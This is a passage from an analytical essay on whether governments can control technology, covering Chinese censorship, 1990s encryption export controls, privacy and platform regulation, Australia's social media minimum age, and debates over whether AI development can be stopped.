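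Chen and Yang gave another group the same tool and, for four months, paid them small rewards for answering quizzes about stories from foreign news outlets. These students kept reading the outlets after the rewards stopped. They learned more about politics and trusted their government less, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Their earlier indifference seems to have come from not knowing what they were missing, and years of censorship may be part of the reason. Students also passed some of what they learned to their roommates, but Chen and Yang estimated that the news would not spread fast enough to threaten the system even if many more people had the tool.

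These were students at elite universities who had agreed to take part, and other Chinese people might behave differently. Demand can also change quickly. When the government blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that many users got VPNs to keep sharing photographs, and then joined Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked for years. Censors seem to be most effective when people do not notice that anything has been removed.

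Clinton was wrong that the Chinese government could not control the internet. Johnson and Post's argument also failed, even though they had limited it to countries that wanted to take part in global commerce. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and became the world's largest exporter while filtering the internet throughout. It let businesses use approved private connections, which preserved most of the trade without giving the whole public access to uncensored news.

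### Encryption

The claim that technology is beyond control came closest to being right about encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Timothy May, a retired Intel physicist, predicted in a 1988 manifesto that encryption would put trade and conversation beyond the reach of taxes and police. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning replied that this was not inevitable, because governments could encourage systems that kept a spare key for the police. Ludlow's *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias* reprints both sides of the debate.

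The Clinton administration tried Denning's approach in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed for telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that identified the chip and contained a scrambled copy of the key to that call. Police with a warrant could collect both halves of the chip's key, unscramble the block and listen.

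The receiving chip checked the block, so that nobody could leave it out and still make the call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check was only 16 bits long, so a meaningless block would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A computer could find one that passed in less than an hour, and the caller would then have the government's strong encryption without the spare key. But the bigger problem was that nobody had to use Clipper. Criminals could choose something else, foreigners did not want telephones that Americans could tap, and hardly anyone except the government bought the phones. Officials had given up on the chip by 1996.

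Export controls lasted longer. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and for most of the 1990s companies could freely export only products with keys of about 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^88 times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit ones. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. The limit therefore kept freely exported encryption weak enough for a government to break. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used spare time on about 120 computers to break the encryption in the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days.

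By then strong encryption had spread abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had finished a free program called PGP in 1991, and within days people had copied it overseas. Federal authorities investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Books were exempt from the controls, so his supporters printed the program as a book, posted it to Europe and scanned the pages into a computer. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that the rules now mainly protected their foreign competitors, and some courts had begun to treat computer code as speech. In January 2000 the government let companies sell most encryption products of any strength to most of the world.

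This is one of the few cases in which a claim that technology was uncontrollable seems to have changed a decision, mainly because the claim was accurate. The intelligence agencies badly wanted to keep the controls, but they lost the argument after encryption had spread. It spread partly because Zimmermann and others set out to make it too late to control. Zimmermann hurried to release PGP because the Senate was considering a bill that might have required spare keys for the police, and he wanted people to have the program first. By Biggs's test this was not a self-fulfilling prophecy, because Zimmermann and the others knew they were helping to make the claim true.

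Even so, the export rules were of some use to the government while they lasted. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and outside North America that was usually the weak version. As late as 2015, researchers found that an attacker could still trick about a third of secure websites into accepting the old export-strength keys.

Governments now focus on companies rather than on the mathematics of encryption. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it a way into customers' encrypted backups. Apple refused to build one and in February withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. American officials announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers had reported a new order limited to British customers. People in Britain can still download free encryption software that neither Apple nor the police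 can break, but most won't, so they have lost the protection. Other countries are having the same argument. In the summer of 2026 Michael Geist, who had written about Gilmore's maxim in *Business in the Hotseat over Net Censorship* (2008), asked whether any compromise on encryption was possible in Canada's Bill C-22.

The claim that governments could not control encryption was right about its spread and about people determined to use it, but wrong about what large companies provide to everyone else. This distinction matters now because some people cite the 1990s as proof that nobody can stop AI.

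### What partial enforcement achieves

Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016) found Barlow still standing by his Declaration, and suggested that his best example was copyright. Record companies shut down Napster, the first big service for swapping music, in 2001, but its users moved to others that had no central computer to switch off. The companies accused some 35,000 Americans of illegal copying, to little effect, and worldwide sales of recorded music fell by about 40% between 1999 and 2014. Sales recovered when people could pay a small monthly fee to hear almost everything, which was easier than copying it illegally. The law helped by making the illegal services unreliable and cutting them off from ordinary investors and advertisers, but it failed as long as the only legal choice was much worse than the illegal one.

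In June 2025, 28 years after *Reno*, the Supreme Court reached a different result on online pornography, upholding a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check that their visitors are adults. Many other states have similar laws. David Lang and colleagues used search records to study the laws' effect in 2025. Searches for the largest site that obeyed the laws fell by about half. Searches for the largest site that ignored them rose by nearly as much in percentage terms, and searches for VPNs rose by about a quarter.

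Britain brought in age checks the next month. According to Ofcom, the regulator, daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. These figures don't show how many users were children. Age checks probably stop an eleven-year-old from coming across pornography by accident, but probably don't stop a sixteen-year-old who is looking for it. Whether that counts as success depends on which of them the law was meant to protect. The law may have made things worse for the sixteen-year-old if he ends up on a site that obeys no rules.

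Governments that want more complete control have to accept much more disruption. In January 2026, during mass protests, Iran cut almost the whole country off from the internet for weeks. This was the first of the two choices that Johnson and Post had described, and it stopped shops and banks from working as well as hindering protesters. Some people still got messages out through smuggled satellite terminals, which the authorities tried to jam.

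Enforcement is weakest against people who operate from a country that protects them and need nobody's permission to reach their victims. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses to online crime in 2024, a third more than the year before. Much of the fraud comes from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs force trafficked workers to swindle strangers by text message. The victims often pay in cryptocurrency, so no bank has to approve the payment. May had hoped for something like cryptocurrency. But in October 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had taken control of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. They linked the bitcoin to Chen Zhi, the head of a large Cambodian company, and accused him of running such compounds. He remained in Cambodia, out of their reach, until the Cambodian government arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China.

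## Social media and personal data, 1999 to 2026

In 1999, the computer maker Sun Microsystems was launching Jini, software that helped devices find each other on a network. When a reporter asked how Sun would protect users' privacy, Scott McNealy, who ran the company, called the issue a "red herring" and said, "You have zero privacy anyway. Get over it." This was a lateness claim, that there was nothing left for the law to protect. Ira Magaziner had made an unenforceability claim that same year, when he told a conference in Munich that rules for the internet did not work.

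Schneier (1999), in *Sun and Privacy*, forwarded Wired's report of McNealy's remark to a mailing list the next day. Fulgham (1999) replied within the hour that Sun belonged to the Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of companies that wanted self-regulation and hoped to prevent a privacy law. Companies seldom campaign against a law they think can have no effect. McNealy also seems to have thought some privacy was left. Years later, according to IAPP's *Sun Microsystems CEO talks surveillance fears*, he said he didn't mind what Google knew about him, because he could switch providers, but that government knowledge of his personal life scared him "to death".

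Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, made a milder version of the claim on 8 January 2010. He told the interviewer Michael Arrington that people had become comfortable sharing more information with more people, and said "that social norm is just something that has evolved over time" (quoted in ITPro, *Facebook's Zuckerberg says people don't expect web privacy*). Headlines reported this as an announcement that the age of privacy was over. As the blog post *the social norms now* (2010) points out, Zuckerberg never said so, but Arrington argued that it was already over and that credit agencies had started the process.

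Facebook had helped to change the norm. A month earlier, it had changed its privacy settings and made public some information that members had chosen to hide, such as their lists of friends. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Is Privacy on Facebook So Last Decade?*, the company had called privacy "the vector around which Facebook operates" two years before. The researcher danah boyd disputed the claim about norms. In *Privacy no longer a social norm, says Facebook founder* (Johnson, 2010), she said that young people had always cared about privacy, but that a teenager who cannot keep adults out of the bedroom may find the internet more private than home.

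Better evidence came in 2013, when Fred Stutzman, Ralph Gross and Alessandro Acquisti published a study of 5,076 Facebook users at one American university. From 2005 to 2009 these users showed strangers less and less of their personal information. The trend stopped, and for some kinds of information reversed, after Facebook changed its settings. Students at one university may not be typical, but the norm among them was moving away from the openness Zuckerberg described until his company intervened.

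A regulator could also still act. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, accused Facebook of deceiving its members with the 2009 changes, and the company agreed to twenty years of privacy audits. In 2019 the commission fined it a record $5 billion for breaking that agreement, but this was about one month of Facebook's revenue.

### Too large to moderate

Some people also argued that users posted too much for companies to control. In 1995 Congressman Bob Goodlatte said that services such as Prodigy could not edit the thousands of pages of information that reached them every day. By the late 2010s, Facebook's users were uploading about 350 million photographs a day. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, argued in 2019 that nobody could moderate content well on this scale. He calculated that if Facebook judged 99.9% of those photographs correctly,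 it would still make 350,000 mistakes a day, and he said journalists could always find some outrageous ones.

His arithmetic is right, and it is a good argument against a law that punishes every mistake, but not against requiring a company to answer complaints or hire enough staff. A platform with twice as many users has roughly twice as many posts to check, but also about twice as much advertising revenue to pay for checking them. Facebook roughly tripled its number of reviewers, to about 15,000, between early 2017 and the end of 2018, when politicians in several countries were threatening it with new laws. In early 2015 it had only two people who could review posts in Burmese, though it could afford more. Millions of people in Myanmar used Facebook, and activists had warned the company about posts inciting violence against the Rohingya minority.

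### Zuboff on inevitability as a business doctrine

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies deliberately used claims that technology is beyond control. She used "inevitabilism" to mean the doctrine that sensors and software will soon record everything people do, whatever anyone wants. Between 2012 and 2015 she asked 52 data scientists and other specialists, from 19 companies, why so many people in their industry said this. Nearly all thought the talk of inevitability was a cover for making money.

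Zuboff also described four stages by which a company can make a lateness claim come true. First, the company takes data without asking, as Google did when its Street View cars photographed people's homes and recorded data from their wireless networks. Second, people get used to the service while lawsuits and inquiries proceed slowly. Third, the company makes changes that satisfy regulators for the moment. Fourth, it redirects the project towards other ways of collecting data. By the time a court rules, many people depend on the service and would object to losing it.

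The critic Evgeny Morozov, in a review in The Baffler, objected that Zuboff's theory is circular. He argued that it explains data collection as a requirement of surveillance capitalism, but defines surveillance capitalism as the system in which companies collect data. He thought that ordinary competition and the pursuit of profit explained most of what she described. If he is right, Zuboff comes close to the determinism she criticises, since she describes an economic logic that compels companies much as determinists say technology compels societies. Her interviews are good evidence that insiders did not believe the talk of inevitability, but they can't show that it persuaded any legislator.

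### Digital resignation

Companies also answered calls for regulation by saying that people willingly exchanged their data for discounts and free services. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper tested this in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), a telephone survey of 1,506 American adults who used the internet. They asked whether it was fair for companies to collect information about people without their knowledge in return for a discount, and 91% said no.

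They then asked people about control over what marketers could learn about them online. Of those asked, 84% agreed that they wanted this control, and 65% agreed that they had come to accept having little of it. The researchers called the 58% who agreed with both statements "resigned", meaning that they expected something they did not want and felt unable to prevent it.

Resignation can look like consent to anyone who sees only what people do. Suppose a supermarket offers a shopper a $5 discount for her data, and she values her privacy at $20. She refuses if she thinks refusing will keep the data private. But if she thinks other companies will probably get the data anyway, so that refusing has only a one-in-five chance of keeping it private, refusing is worth $4 to her and she takes the discount. The supermarket cannot tell her from a shopper who hardly cares about privacy. When the survey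 described a similar offer, 43% of people accepted it, and those who knew more about what companies do with data were more likely to accept.

In a 2019 article, *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation*, Draper and Turow argued that companies encourage this resignation by reassuring people without changing much, making the relevant settings hard to find, writing in jargon, and using misleading names such as "privacy policy". In the 2015 survey, 65% of people did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission.

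The surveys cannot show that companies caused the resignation, because people may feel they have little control simply because they have noticed, correctly, that they do. It would take experiments to separate the effect of being told that privacy is dead from the effect of living with data collection. The 58% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. With statements this popular, about 55% of people would agree with both even if their answers were unrelated. Resignation does not seem to have turned people against laws, either. In a survey that Turow and his colleagues published in 2023, nearly 80% of Americans thought it urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal data.

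### Four European laws

European governments passed such laws long after McNealy said it was too late. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data, and lets regulators fine them up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. Mert Demirer and colleagues studied the records of a large cloud-computing provider. They found that two years after the regulation took effect, European firms were storing 26% less data than comparable American firms, so companies had partly reversed a practice that had become normal.

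The GDPR has failed most visibly on consent. Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the cookie banners on 680 popular British websites in 2020 and found that only 11.8% met the law's basic requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. In an experiment with 40 people, moving the "reject" button off the first screen raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. Presumably, many who clicked "accept" would have clicked "reject" if that button had been on the first screen.

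Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018. It required large platforms to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts about refugees became less hateful, and that attacks on refugees fell more in places where more people followed the far right on Facebook, though only by about 1% for each standard deviation in far-right social media use. Facebook avoided part of the law by making its complaint form hard to find. In the first half of 2018 it reported complaints about 1,704 posts, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for publishing incomplete figures.

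The EU's Digital Services Act has covered the largest platforms since August 2023. It requires them to assess the risks their services create, explain each decision to remove a post, and let users appeal. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions since 2024, about 30% of those that users challenged. Some platforms already allowed appeals, so not all of these reversals are due to the law. Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened its case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and took two years to impose its first fine, of €120 million. It left the questions about illegal content for later.

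Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its rules to protect children took effect in July 2025. Ofcom found that visits to pornography sites from Britain fell by almost a third over the next three months, although part of the fall came from visitors using VPNs to hide their location. Ofcom has had less success with websites that have no staff or property in Britain. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. Jack Goldsmith had explained in 1998 why a country has little power over people who live and keep their money elsewhere.

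### Australia's minimum age

In late 2024, when Facebook was twenty years old and most teenagers used social media, Australia's parliament set a minimum age of 16 for holding an account. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, applied it first to ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They must take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children from having accounts, and a court can fine them up to A$49.5 million if they don't. Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still watch anything a platform shows to people without an account.

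Platforms may choose their own methods of checking ages, but the regulator recommends several in succession:

1. The platform asks for a date of birth, which it may not rely on alone.
2. Its software looks for signs that a user is younger than he says, such as the way he uses the account.
3. If the software flags the account, the user takes a picture of himself and a program estimates his age from his face.
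4. If doubt remains, he has to provide an identity document or a bank record.

eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report on the first three months, describes how this went wrong. Most platforms did not check new users' ages at or near sign-up beyond asking for a date of birth. At least one platform invited users who had already given an age under 16 to take a face test, although such tests make more errors for people close to 16. Some allowed ten or more attempts at a test when the companies that supply such tests recommend at most five. If the program wrongly passes a 15-year-old one time in five, and each attempt is independent, he has a 67% chance of getting through in five attempts and an 89% chance in ten.

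The platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 300,000 others by the following March. Many children had several accounts, some of them unused, so these totals are not the number of children affected. At the end of the first year, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said the law had affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts on its services, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*.

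Most children who had accounts kept them. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety Commissioner, 2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and found that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before the law to 42.1% about three months after it. The share who had used one of the platforms in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. An earlier survey of parents had found a larger fall in accounts, from 49.7% to 31.3%. That survey covered slightly younger children, which may explain some of the difference, but parents may also have known less than they thought. In the later survey, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

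*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) is the main independent evaluation of the law. The researchers surveyed 408 teenagers before the law and three months after it, and found that more than 85% of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms. They also compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, and found no clear sign of the jump in social media use that would be expected at that age if the law was working well.

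The law may still have had an effect. Barnes and colleagues designed their study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed one of 10 or 15. It also covered the ages at which face tests work worst. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which may be a sign of some effect. BMJ Group lists the South Australian government, whose premier had campaigned for an age limit, among the study's funders, so the disappointing result is unlikely to reflect the funders' wishes.

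The Family Online Safety Institute, whose members include technology companies, gave a more positive account in *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026). Most parents and children reported benefits to children's mental health, although half of the children kept at least some accounts. People who expect a policy to help may report that it has, and the regulator's survey found little change in children's wellbeing.

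Opponents of the age limit had predicted that children would get around it. Some did. In the regulator's survey, 37.1% of the children who kept accounts had listed their age as 16 or over. But the most common explanation, at 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Few had used a VPN, probably because they didn't need one. So far the survey is better evidence of how little the companies have done than of whether anyone could enforce the law.

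Communications minister Anika Wells accused the companies of doing "the absolute bare minimum because they want these laws to fail" (*Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban*, San Mateo Daily Journal). Meta replied that determining age online is difficult for the whole industry, which is true, especially around the age of 16. But the companies that say age checks do not work also run the checks, and other governments are watching the results. By June 2026 Britain had announced a similar limit, and France's National Assembly had voted for one at 15. A company that wanted to discourage other governments from setting limits would have a reason to let the Australian law fail. Nobody has produced evidence that any company did so on purpose.

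The Australian government responded by trying to strengthen the law. In June it proposed to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). In October Bloomberg reported that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (cited in Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*). On 3 November the High Court began to hear challenges from Reddit and a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project. The group's case rests on the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). The government's lawyers called the law a "modest" measure (Reuters, 2026, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step,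 says govt*).

The law may already have changed what children believe about each other. The share who thought most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Many people use social media mainly because others do, so these beliefs matter. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The students wanted $59 on average, but they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave together. No student could bring this about alone, just as no cotton master in 1808 could raise weavers' pay alone while his competitors kept cutting it.

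### Phones in schools

School phone bans are much easier to enforce, because a teacher can see a phone and take it away. By the end of 2024, UNESCO had counted 79 education systems with some kind of ban. In the largest randomised trial, which covered nearly 17,000 students at ten Indian colleges, Alp Sungu and colleagues had some students put their phones in a box before class. Those students got slightly better grades, by 0.086 of a standard deviation, and weaker students gained more.

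David Figlio and Umut Özek studied a large Florida school district after the state banned phones in class in 2023. Suspensions rose sharply in the first year, especially among Black students, as schools punished pupils who broke the rule. By the second year, suspensions had mostly returned to normal and test scores had risen by about one percentile. In England, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 20 schools that restricted phones with 10 that allowed them, and found no difference in pupils' mental wellbeing. Pupils at the stricter schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, but their total use over the week was about the same. The study was not randomised, so the two groups of schools may have differed in other ways. School restrictions seem to help learning a little, but they cover only six or seven hours a day and don't control phone use at home.

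### The American trials

In the United States, existing law applied more widely than the companies had argued. On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety and ordered it to pay $375 million. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the next day a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child.

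Section 230, which shields online services from liability for users' posts, had defeated many earlier lawsuits. The plaintiff's lawyers avoided it by suing over design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

Critics answer that design and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed would addict nobody if the videos were dull. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warned people against celebrating, although the site had criticised Meta for years. An appeal court may agree with the critics. The Los Angeles jury decided only whether the companies had harmed one person, so its verdict is weak evidence about the average teenager. But thousands of similar cases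 were pending, and Snap and TikTok had settled with the same plaintiff before the trial. The companies could no longer assume that Section 230 would stop such cases from reaching a jury.

### Why the laws came so late

Section 230 probably explains more of the American delay than talk of inevitability does. European executives and politicians heard the same claims about the internet as Americans. But under a European directive of 2000, a company that hosted illegal material could lose its protection if it knew about the material and left it up. European governments could therefore build on a law that gave companies weaker immunity, while American judges dismissed cases that might have exposed the companies' internal research years earlier.

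Lobbying matters more for privacy and child safety, where Section 230 left Congress free to pass new laws. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that children use. House leaders never brought it to a vote. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying that year. Another obstacle was the fear among civil-liberties groups and some Republicans that the bill would lead to censorship. Lobbying does not always succeed. Companies fought hard against the GDPR, and members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments to it, but Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance helped its supporters win.

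Legislators also had a legitimate reason to hesitate, because the evidence of harm was mixed. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. In 2022 Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that Facebook had reached at different times, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. Both sides of the debate could therefore cite evidence, although the two results are compatible, since a small average effect can include serious harm to some people.

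The companies had some influence over this uncertainty because they held the best data. According to court filings that became public in November 2025, Meta dropped a study in 2020 after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said the study's method was flawed because participants may have expected to feel better.

The claim that it was too late probably delayed the laws less than any of these did. Feeling resigned may have led people to put less pressure on politicians, but most Americans kept telling pollsters that they wanted regulation. Zuckerberg also changed his public position well before Congress acted, telling a House committee in April 2018 that it was "inevitable that there will need to be some regulation". By the end of 2025, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

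## The argument that AI cannot be stopped

Companies that collected personal data told governments it was too late to control something people already used. AI able to do everything people can do does not exist yet, but the boldest claim about AI is that somebody will build it whatever governments decide.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy

In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that work on machines more intelligent than people would go on even if every government in the world feared the result, because "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected such machines within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought computer hardware would keep improving and intelligent machines would design still better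 ones. He called their arrival a singularity because he thought the old ways of forecasting would fail after it.

Vinge's argument relies on rivalry, but he applied it to the case where it is weakest, in which every government is deeply afraid of AI. The "someone else" who developed it would then have to be a company or a secret group that could gather enough computers in defiance of all those governments.

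The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the argument about hardware into a law of history. In his account, each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over before the old one stops improving, so overall progress stays exponential. He traced this curve back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took Kurzweil's forecasts seriously and was appalled. In his 2000 Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. He most feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so one accident or one small group could do enormous harm. He thought there was still time to change course, but warned that "the last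 chance to assert control" was approaching fast.

Joy cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons as evidence that relinquishment could work. He thought the country had reasoned that such weapons would be hard to create but easy for others to copy. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for the new technologies. Inspectors after 1945 could look for uranium and radioactivity, but inspectors of nanotechnology would have to look inside private companies, which would sacrifice some privacy and trade secrets.

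The renunciation of biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and secretly kept its programme. But the United States lost little by giving them up, since its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

The philosopher Max More replied to Joy within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unrealistic and complained that Joy had ignored people who had studied the subject for years. Kurzweil accepted a narrow form of relinquishment, such as a ban on nanomachines that can copy themselves in the wild, but thought that only a totalitarian government could suppress whole fields. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that Joy had projected the technology forward without considering how people would respond to it. Genetically modified food, for example, had looked unstoppable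 in the mid-1990s, but by 2000 worried shoppers had driven it out of most British supermarkets.

Joy also thought the breakthrough leading to machines that build things molecule by molecule was quite likely within 20 years. Such machines do not exist, although no government banned the work.

### Different views of history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about the future of AI largely because they hold different views of history, and that technical expertise cannot settle those differences. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Vinge and Kurzweil were certain that it would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a weaker claim, that transformation is likely if present trends continue and if machines far more intelligent than people are possible. Some skeptics forecast slower growth, and others think nobody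 can usefully forecast so far ahead.

Kurzweil had a long argument about this with the forecaster Theodore Modis, who believes that growth under competition always follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. Early on, an S-curve looks like an exponential. On the simplest S-curve, a technology at 5% of its limit is only 5% below a pure exponential, and few measures of technical progress are that precise. Nobody can tell from the early data which man is right without knowing the ceiling, and ceilings are hard to guess. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

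Most of the skeptics whom Fisher and Severini cite expected AI to improve much more slowly than it has since January 2025. This progress is good evidence of what people can build when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars and face few legal restrictions. No major government has seriously tried to stop them, so the progress is poor evidence of what would happen if governments did.

### Does every invention arrive on time?

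Vinge gave almost no history to support his claim about competition. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) try to supply some in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and sells AI developers simulated jobs for training their systems. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. This commercial interest is a reason to check their examples carefully, though the examples may still be right.

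Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that more than one person made at about the same time. Charles Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote Robert Merton, the sociologist who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, as saying that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

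Multiple discoveries can be common even if people miss many possible inventions. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained why by imagining blindfolded people picking apples. If 1,000 people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, about 368 apples will have one hand on them, 264 will have two or more, and 368 will have none. With 2,000 people, more than two-thirds of the apples that anyone touches will have two or more hands on them, which is the pattern Merton described, but about 135 apples will still have none. Those untouched apples represent the inventions that people missed, which a historian who studies only actual inventions will not notice.

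Price's picture of people reaching independently for the same apple gives Barnett and colleagues some support on AI, because a great many people are now pursuing the same advances. However, these people are not independent, because most of them depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips.

Simultaneous invention is also weak evidence of what people will do with an invention afterwards. Bell and Gray both developed the telephone, but by 1914 the United States had roughly ten telephones for every hundred people and France had fewer than one. France was poorer, but it was hardly a backward country. Its government had taken over the telephone network in 1889 and then severely underfunded it.

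Barnett and colleagues also point to similar developments in societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, they write, the Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed irrigated farming, planned cities, currency, monarchy, tax officials and professional armies. They also list the number zero, but Europeans had borrowed it from India by way of Arab mathematicians. They conclude from these parallels that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

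In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago uses the history of the wheel to answer the argument that AI cannot be stopped. The title is his word for the belief that technology is predestined and that nobody is therefore to blame for building it. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Farther south, the Incas ruled perhaps ten million people without carts, money or ordinary writing. Drago is also a founder of Workshop Labs, a company developing AI that works for individual users, so both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in it.

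Mexico's lack of carts before the Spanish came is a good objection to the idea that every society takes the same steps in the same order, but it is not an example of restraint. Mexico had no oxen or horses then, and much of the country is steep. Drago correctly replies that people could have pushed handcarts, but nobody seems to have considered carts and decided against them.

The time between independent inventions is a bigger problem for Barnett and colleagues. People in Mesopotamia were writing before 3000 BC, and people in Mexico began about two thousand years later. Societies that converge this slowly may well develop the same technologies eventually, but a government could still control a technology for longer than any government has lasted.

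### Failed bans, and what counts as failure

Barnett and colleagues then list failed attempts at control, including the British ban on exporting machinery, which lasted about seventy years, and American controls on encryption, which they say collapsed within five years. The main rules on exporting encryption actually lasted for most of the 1990s. Their oldest example is the printing press. Catholic monarchs tried to control it with licences and censorship, but Protestantism still grew.

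Protestantism grew in Germany, England and the Netherlands. In Spain, the Inquisition destroyed the small Protestant groups in Seville and Valladolid around 1560, and the country stayed Catholic. Spain's rulers used printing themselves and wanted to control what people printed, not abolish the press. For a long time they mostly succeeded. Printing also spread more slowly than its advantages would suggest. The first officially approved press for books in Ottoman Turkish dates from 1727, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether earlier sultans had forbidden such presses or readers preferred manuscripts.

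Barnett and colleagues don't count nuclear power as a success for control, because people can burn coal or gas instead. They think the true test is a technology with no substitute, and choose nuclear weapons as their example. The choice is fair, but most countries able to build the bomb did not, which is also a difficulty for Dafoe's theory. Their claim holds for the world as a whole, because one country building the bomb is enough, but not for each country separately.

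They regard human cloning as a weak counterexample. They argue that cloned children would take decades to give any country an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. They are right that cloning proves little, since it is dangerous and few people want it. But this defense narrows their claim. Early in the essay, they say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. Here they claim only that people cannot forgo a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

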